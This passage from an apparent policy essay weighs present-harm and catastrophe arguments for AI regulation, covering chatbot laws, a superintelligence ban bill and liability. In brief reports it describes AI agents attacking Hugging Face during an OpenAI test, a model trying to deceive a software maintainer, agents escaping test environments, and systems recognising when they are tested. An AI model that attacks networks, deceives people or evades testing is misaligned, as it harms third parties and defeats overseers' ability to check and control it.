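Price considers the objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, that his rule would forbid almost anything because someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. He answers that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that many leading scientists have raised it about AI and give probabilities that are far from tiny. He also argues that people who want to dismiss the risk of extinction should need a very strong case, just as criminal courts demand more of the prosecution because wrongly convicting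 someone is so harmful.

Price argues persuasively that the risk deserves attention. If the probability is anywhere near 5%, governments should pay for research and monitoring whether or not the attack on Hugging Face raised it to 14%. His rule is less helpful for deciding on a halt, because a halt would also do harm, for example by delaying medical discoveries. Someone who takes extinction literally will think a 5% risk justifies almost any halt that works. The serious disagreements are then about whether 5% is a real estimate or a guess, and whether a halt would lower the risk or only move the work to another country.

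### Chatbot laws and a ban on superintelligence

Recent American laws and bills show how the two kinds of argument lead to different policies. The details in the table come from Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), Singh's *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026), and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

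| Measure | Main requirement | Status | Argument behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Adam's Law | Age checks or child protections for everyone, risk assessments before release, independent audits | Signed September 2026 | Present harm |
| New York's chatbot law | No chatbots that pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or build emotional dependency in users under 18 | Signed October 2026 | Present harm |
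| FRONTIER Act | Mandatory independent verification | Proposed | Both |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced AI until safety rules exist | Proposed | Catastrophe |

The chatbot laws closely match the harms that prompted them. New York can fine a company up to $25,000 for a violation. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already required chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have procedures for users who mention suicide. Adam's Law adds protective settings for children, such as turning off long-term memory by default, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's new child protection laws also limit chatbot sessions.

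Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that anger over suicides would produce more than age limits and warning labels. California did adopt risk assessments and audits. But the assessments cover harm to children, including psychological harm, privacy intrusions and discrimination. They don't cover the risk that an AI agent would attack a computer network, and a company that keeps children off its chatbot avoids most of the new duties. Adam's Law also would not have applied to the model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released it to anyone. The law may still be useful preparation because regulators and auditors will gain experience inspecting AI products.

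The superintelligence ban proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is much more sweeping. Their bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Companies would need a new federal department's approval before deploying advanced AI, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department would also work with the State Department on international agreements. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, called for "a more measured approach".

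Even many chatbot lawsuits would not justify such a bill, because a country can protect children from chatbots without stopping anyone from building more capable AI. Protecting children from chatbots resembles adapting to climate change, while halting AI development resembles cutting emissions. New York's law protects children there whatever other countries do, just as a flood wall protects a town. But a halt in one country leaves the danger in place if companies elsewhere carry on, which is why some people in the industry object to a domestic pause without an international agreement.

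The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. This is the bill's only link to present evidence, since researchers can test for these abilities today. But Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer in July 2026, so the deception clause, read strictly, might ban models already in use.

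Arguments about catastrophe can also support more modest laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. People with different fears support independent verification, as in the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI has backed it. Kasirzadeh recommends combining central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation, with a network of bodies that track smaller harms, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

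### A rogue agent or a careless company

Liability is the remedy that most clearly depends on past damage, and it creates a tension for people who fear a loss of control. The attack illustrates that fear better the more the agents seem to have acted on their own, but the case for making OpenAI pay is stronger the more preventable the attack seems.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue" for this reason. They warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, rather than on how managers designed the test, may end up making the company's defence for it. Singh agrees that the word hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the attack possible.

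They are right about the legal risk, but both descriptions can be true. A zoo that leaves a gate open is responsible when a tiger gets out, and the tiger is still dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan take roughly this position. They want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they say controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs more research. An advocate who takes this position can support California's suit without giving up the argument about future systems.

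The tension also affects the choice of policy. If known precautions would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, liability and better security may be enough. A halt makes sense only if precautions will at some point stop working. The attack is good evidence that OpenAI did not take adequate precautions in July 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether adequate precautions will exist for later systems.

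### What present harms add to the case

Claims about present harm can be proved wrong, which makes them more useful to people who have not made up their minds. Researchers can check whether young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind, or rerun a model with its filters on. A claim that AI will probably cause human extinction can't be checked in time, and AI has no equivalent of Hansen's 1988 climate projections, which other scientists could compare with measurements thirty years later.

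Present harms also have victims who can testify and sue. An American court normally requires a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury, which Hugging Face can do and a person worried about extinction can't. German law let Saúl Luciano Lliuya sue over a threatened flood, but he lost because the risk was only about 1% in thirty years. That is a hundred thousand times the limit Price suggests for a risk to the species, so a lawsuit over extinction risk could fail even if the risk were far above that limit.

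The attack on Hugging Face has already prompted investigations by officials who might never have acted on a forecast. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate subcommittee, a joint effort by several states, and separate investigations in Alabama, California, Florida and Montana, which include both Republican-led and Democratic-led states. Several of these officials can demand documents, which would help researchers learn how the behaviour arose.

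A wider coalition also affects who writes the laws. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that organise will shape the result. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, he warned, "its concerns will be left out". Anton Leicht worries that a coalition with too many other concerns will also leave them out. Adam's Law gives some support to both views, since a campaign about children won independent audits, but the audits cover only harm to children.

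### What a focus on present harms can cost

Weak attributions are the easiest problem to avoid. Campaigners who say that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs will lose credibility when an economist corrects them. True stories can also be exaggerated. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely shared account of the Hugging Face attack in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who called Patel's account "dangerously misleading" while agreeing that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things. METR's findings were alarming without the exaggeration, which gave sceptics an easier target, as Gore's use of Katrina had.

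Delay is a more serious problem. If lawmakers come to expect attributed damage before they act, they will act too late on any danger whose first serious instance is irreversible. Price notes that people cannot learn about novel risks by trial and error. Climate campaigners faced a milder version of this, because warming increases gradually and people have suffered many damaging heatwaves well short of a global catastrophe. With AI, there may be fewer such warnings, or none clear enough to persuade the people who could respond.

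A movement that concentrates on measurable harm might also neglect the worst cases. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu et al., 2022) argues that climate research has neglected them. It cites text analyses of IPCC reports, which found that warming of 3°C or more gets too little coverage for its likelihood, and that coverage has shifted over time towards 2°C and below. Yet the IPCC leaves an 18% probability that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. The paper calls for research into how such warming could lead to famine, war or the collapse of societies, and whether it could contribute to human extinction.

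Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied later that year, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, that scientists already give extreme futures plenty of attention. By their count, the highest-emission scenarios, which many researchers now consider implausible, make up about half of scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts. They also warn that fear of an apocalypse can lead to rash or cruel policies. Predictions of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, contributed to programmes of forced sterilisation and abortion. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke, a political scientist, also objects to using worst cases to motivate political action.

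Kemp and colleagues replied that a scenario describes only emissions, so counting scenarios does not measure how much researchers have studied catastrophe. Their argument is the stronger one on this point. A researcher can use a very high emissions scenario to project maize yields without asking what a government would do if harvests failed in several countries at once. Even the moderate scenario that Burgess and colleagues prefer gives 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, a range that extends above the 3°C that Kemp and colleagues call extreme. But their critics are right that exaggerated emissions are a poor basis for studying the worst case, and that fear of catastrophe can itself do harm.

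AI advocates have reason to take that last warning seriously. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Transformer reports that the man police arrested had written online about existential risk from AI. One attack does not show that talk of extinction causes violence, and the same article notes that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe radicalised people.

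Kemp and colleagues blame the neglect of worst cases on the Paris Agreement's targets, which drew research towards 1.5 and 2°C, on a scientific culture that avoids seeming alarmist, and on the difficulty of studying risks that interact. They do not blame attribution science. The climate case therefore gives little reason to think that arguing from present damage crowds out research on catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi likewise found no consistent sign that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. The causes that Kemp and colleagues name could easily affect AI research. For example, counting how often an agent attacks a simulated network is much simpler than working out how thousands of agents might affect a power grid and a government at the same time.

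Kemp and colleagues also suggest a policy that could reduce the harm from waiting. Governments could agree in advance on a "tail risk treaty", whose stronger commitments would take effect when early-warning indicators pointed to an abrupt change in the climate. An AI version might commit countries to stop training more capable systems if independent testers found, for example, that agents were escaping from well-secured test environments. Present evidence would then trigger a policy meant to prevent catastrophe. Governments would have to choose indicators that give enough warning, and testers would have to be able to measure them in systems that may recognise when they are being tested.
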